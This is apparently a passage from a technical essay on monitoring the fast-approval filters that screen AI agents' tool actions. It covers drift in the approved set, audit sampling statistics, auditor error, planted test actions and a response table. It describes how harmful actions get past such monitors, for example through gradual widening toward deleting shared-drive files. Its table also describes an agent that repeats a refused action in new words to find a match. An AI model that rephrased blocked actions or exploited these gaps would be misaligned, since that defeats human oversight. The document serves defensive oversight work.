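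Pinterest runs a system with this gap. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu et al., 2026) describes a model that scores posts for low quality, passes those below a threshold and escalates the rest to people. Reviewers label the escalated posts, but passed posts get labels mainly through audits. One test of retraining methods measured the share of low-quality posts that would get through if the model passed the lowest-scoring half of posts. That share was 16% after retraining on a representative random sample, but 72% after retraining on the model's own recorded errors, apparently because those errors came from a distorted sample.

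### How the approved set widens itself

A nearest-neighbour filter has no parameters to retrain, but it drifts if it adds its own fast approvals to the approved set. This can happen without an attacker. Suppose a reviewer has approved one action, "delete today's temporary build files", and the threshold is 0.10. Over four days an agent proposes the actions below. Their embeddings are made up, and each is 20 degrees further from the original than the one before.

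| Day | Proposed action | Distance from the reviewed action | Distance from the nearest stored action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delete this week's temporary build files | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | Delete this week's build files | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 3 | Delete this month's build files from the shared drive | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 4 | Delete old files from the shared drive | 0.83 | 0.06 |

All four actions get fast approval. If the set had contained only the reviewed action, the last three would have gone to a deeper check. The escalation rate also falls as the set widens, which looks like an improvement.

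*Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) warns that harmful examples in the training data shift a detector's boundary in unpredictable directions. With a nearest-neighbour rule and a fixed threshold, however, an extra example can only enlarge the region that gets approved. Storing an action that already received fast approval has no other effect, so there is no good reason to store it unless someone has since checked it.

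### Random audits

In the main example from the previous section, the company gives fast approval to 9,496 actions a day, of which 6 are harmful. If it audits a random 1% of these approvals, auditors make about 95 checks a day. Each check has a 1 in 1,580 chance of finding a harmful action, so even perfect auditors would find one only every 17 days, while about 100 others ran.

A long run without a find is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a share *h* of fast approvals is harmful, the chance that *n* random audits find nothing is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound, with 95% confidence, of roughly

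*h* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 3,000 clean audits, about a month's work, the bound is 0.1%. But 0.1% of all the company's actions are harmful, so a clean month doesn't show that the filter does any better than approving everything. Even if 6 harmful actions got through every day, there would be a 15% chance of a clean month. Showing that the rate is below the earlier break-even point of 1 in 20,000 would take about 60,000 clean audits, or 21 months.

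The formula also requires auditors to choose actions at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the labels people have collected don't by themselves determine the labels they haven't collected. If auditors check 95 actions and find no harm, the other 9,401 could in principle all be harmful. Only random selection makes that implausible, so auditors lose this assurance if they pick actions that look odd or are quick to read.

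### Auditing powerful tools more often

Auditors will find more harm if they concentrate on tools that can do more damage. Suppose about 1,500 of the actions fast-approved each day write, send or delete something, and these include 5 of the 6 harmful actions. The company still makes 95 audits a day but checks these actions at a higher rate than the rest.

| Fast approvals | Number a day | Harmful | Audits a day | Chance of an audit | Weight of each find |
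|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write, send or delete | 1,500 | 5 | 75 | 5% | 20 |
| Everything else | 8,000 | 1 | 20 | 0.25% | 400 |

Perfect auditors would now find a harmful action about every four days instead of every 17. About 0.27% of the audited actions would be harmful, four times the true share. To correct for this, the company counts each harmful action found as 1/*p* actions, where *p* is that action's chance of being audited. Over 100 days it would expect to find 25 harmful actions among the powerful tools, which count as 500, and 0.25 among the rest, which counts as 100. The total is 600, or 6 a day, which matches the true rate.

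The second group is expected to produce only a quarter of a find per 100 days, so most 100-day periods would have none and give an estimate of about 5 a day. A single find there would raise the estimate to about 9. Setting that group's audit chance to zero would save 20 audits a day, but audits would then never find any harm in it.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports more than a year of daily use of this method at Pinterest. Pinterest samples posts in proportion to views multiplied by a risk score. For the same number of labels, this finds 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. Weighting risk more heavily can make the estimate less precise. In the paper's simulation, using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, but raising the score to the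 fourth power made the interval 2.9 times wider than the score itself did, because a few posts with very large weights dominated the estimate.

### When the auditors are wrong

The figures so far are for auditors who catch every harmful action they review. If the company's auditors did no better than Anthropic's paid testers, who stopped 13.6% of planted commands, uniform audits would find a harmful action about once every four months.

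A model could audit all 9,496 fast approvals for about $27 a day, at the $0.0028 per action that *LatentRiskBench* (2026) reports for its automated audit. If the model had the error rates Anthropic measured for its full classifier, it would flag 5 of the 6 harmful actions and 38 harmless ones. A person could read all 43 in under half an hour at 30 seconds each, which would be a far better use of time than 95 random checks.

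The true figures would probably be worse, because the model may also miss a harmful action that resembles approved ones. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a model that audited every action caught 81.5% of unsafe sessions but wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe ones. The auditor also needs context. In one *LatentRiskBench* case, syncing a marketing campaign was routine except that the draft email contained internal prices and was going to an outside platform.

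The median delay is only 0.43 seconds, so the company could run this audit before any irreversible action and audit the rest afterwards.

A model's flags are also a poor measure of how much harm is getting through. If *θ* is the true share of harmful actions, *r* the share of those that the model flags, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it flags, then

measured share = *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*)

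With *r* = 83%, *f* = 0.4% and *θ* = 0.063%, the measured share is 0.45%, about seven times the truth. The Rogan–Gladen correction solves the equation for *θ*:

*θ* = (measured share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

This works only if the company knows *f* very precisely. Anthropic's 0.4% comes from 10,000 calls, so it is uncertain by about 0.12 percentage points either way. That is nearly twice the share the company wants to estimate. It is safer for people to examine every flag, plus a random sample of the unflagged actions to learn what the model misses. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a formal way to combine a few true labels with many machine-made ones.

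A reading of zero is especially suspect. If a detector never flags anything, no statistical correction can recover the true rate from its output. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people then found 23 distinct defects in them. The model that judged the conversations had written 125 notes about suspected bugs across 220 conversations, but nobody had connected those notes to the gate.

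Human reviewers also disagree with each other. For *DelegationBench* (2026), two reviewers independently judged 200 tool calls without knowing which model had made them. In one part of the study, one reviewer judged that 93.9% of calls matched a specified action, and the other judged that 96.0% did. That 2.1-point gap is more than 30 times the share of harmful actions in the example, so a second reviewer should confirm each harmful action found before the company counts it.

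### Planted test actions

Auditors make real finds too rarely for those finds to show whether they are paying attention. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's miss rates in visual searches rise from 10% to 30–40% or more when targets become rare. The studies it reviewed counted anything from 1% to 30% as rare, while the auditors' targets appear once in 1,580 checks, or about 0.06% of the time.

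Airports respond by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage and telling the screener at once when one was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on students who were looking for a T among Ls. Planting extra targets and giving feedback on them helped the students find more of the real ones without more false alarms. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind had been planted. Planting deletions might therefore make auditors better at noticing deletions but do little to help them notice data leaks.

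If the company plants five harmful actions a day among those being audited, it will have 100 results after 20 days. If auditors catch 80 of the planted actions, their detection rate is about 80%, with a 95% interval from 71% to 87%. The company can then divide the number of real harmful actions they found by 0.8 to estimate how many there were among the audited actions.

The company can also test the filter with planted actions. It submits them for scoring, with execution switched off, and counts how many would get fast approval. Each planted action needs a hidden mark that keeps it out of the approved set and the harm statistics.

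Both tests cover only the kinds of harm their designers thought of. Anthropic warns that the 7% miss rate from Apollo Research's synthetic attacks is not the miss rate on real traffic. Old tests are worth keeping because strengthening a classifier can make it miss attacks it used to catch. In the same exercise, on attacks Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

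### Alarms that need no labels

A company can also monitor the distance scores, which are available immediately and need no labels. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes tests that work like a gambler starting with $1 and betting that new scores will differ from old ones. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, so reaching it is strong evidence of a shift.

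These tests assume exchangeable scores, and *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) shows that a self-adapting system can break this assumption for its own monitor. Every addition to the approved set can lower later scores, so the monitor should measure distances from a frozen copy of the set.

The rate of escalation is a worse signal. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) explain in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that harm which slips past a safety classifier doesn't change the number of items it blocks. Their monitor uses the classifier's internal activations to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong. An alarm triggers a new audit, and the system accepts an update only if it passes on data not used in the repair. In simulations, the monitor detected all ten kinds of attack, and the audited repair restored performance in 79 of 100 runs. But the attack typically made up 11.5% of traffic by the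 first alarm. The example company would have lost a great deal long before harmful actions rose from 0.1% to near that level.

### Adding, expiring and removing examples

The approved set can include actions that an audit finds safe, as well as those that pass the deeper check, and each entry should record which check it passed. The reviewer has to judge what the specific action would do, because one run without damage is not enough to show that it is safe. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an agent did damage in 4 of 32 attempts at the same task. For tasks with eight clean attempts, the true rate of damage could still be as high as 37%.

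Approvals should also expire. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) ends a permission after a set time or number of turns, when the context changes, or when the task is complete. Approved examples have to last longer to be useful, but a limit of a few months for tools that write or send would force someone to review old entries.

When a fast approval is confirmed as harmful, the company should delete the known-safe example that the action matched, then check the other actions approved because of that example. It can do this only if the system logs the nearest example for every fast approval.

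Changes elsewhere in the system need their own rules:

- Tools. An approval should apply only to the version of the tool that the reviewer examined. *ToolContractGate* (2026) ties approval to a hash of the tool's specification, but a tool can change its behaviour while the specification stays the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, tested 59 real tools over eleven weeks, and 7 changed their responses although the version numbers had not moved. At that rate, a company with 20 tools would see two or three such changes in the same period. Their remedy is to record a tool's answers to test inputs at approval and compare them later, which catches only changes that the inputs happen to reveal. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) adds that a tool can change between the moment an agent writes a call and the moment it runs, so the check belongs just before execution.
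- The agent's model or instructions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists a change to either as a reason to revoke permissions. Deleting every example seems excessive, since a safe command is usually still safe when a new model writes it. A reasonable compromise is to suspend fast approval until the company has recalibrated on the new model's actions.
- The encoder. Distances between embeddings from different encoders are meaningless, so the company has to embed the approved set again and set a new threshold. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, avoids this for search engines by translating new embeddings into the old space, which preserves 95% to 99% of search quality. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) finds that such reuse only postpones the work. An approval filter has little reason to postpone it, because embedding 10,000 stored actions takes under five minutes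 at the 0.028 seconds each that AESOP's smaller encoder needed.

Recalibration needs reviewed examples from all traffic, including tasks missing from the approved set. Using only fast approvals would make the filter stricter each time, because they all scored below the old threshold. If each new threshold passes 95% of the previous round's fast approvals, after ten rounds the filter would approve only about 60% of what it did at first.

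### Signs of failure

The company should decide in advance how it will respond to each warning, because a team that relies on fast approval will be reluctant to switch it off. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes the same kind of commitment for AI laboratories. If the people responsible for a piece of work can't explain it to an auditor, the laboratory would stop developing it until they can.

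| What the operator sees | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Fast approvals rise while the mix of work stays the same | The approved set is widening | Remove examples that nobody reviewed and score recent actions again |
| Escalations jump after a new tool or model arrives | Unfamiliar but possibly harmless actions | Keep escalating, then add reviewed examples and recalibrate |
| One stored example accounts for many varied approvals | Collisions, or an entry with too few exact fields | Audit those approvals and tighten or delete the entry |
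| A session repeats a refused action in new words | An agent or attacker searching for a match | Send the rest of the session to a deeper check |
| Auditors miss planted actions | Fatigue, or too little context | Shorten the queue, show more facts and repeat recent audits |
| Auditors catch planted actions but find no real harm | Harm is rare, or unlike the planted kinds | Keep the threshold where it is and plant new kinds |
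| An audit or incident reveals a harmful fast approval | A bad example, a changed tool or a threshold that is too loose | Suspend fast approval for that tool, trace the example and check everything else it let through |
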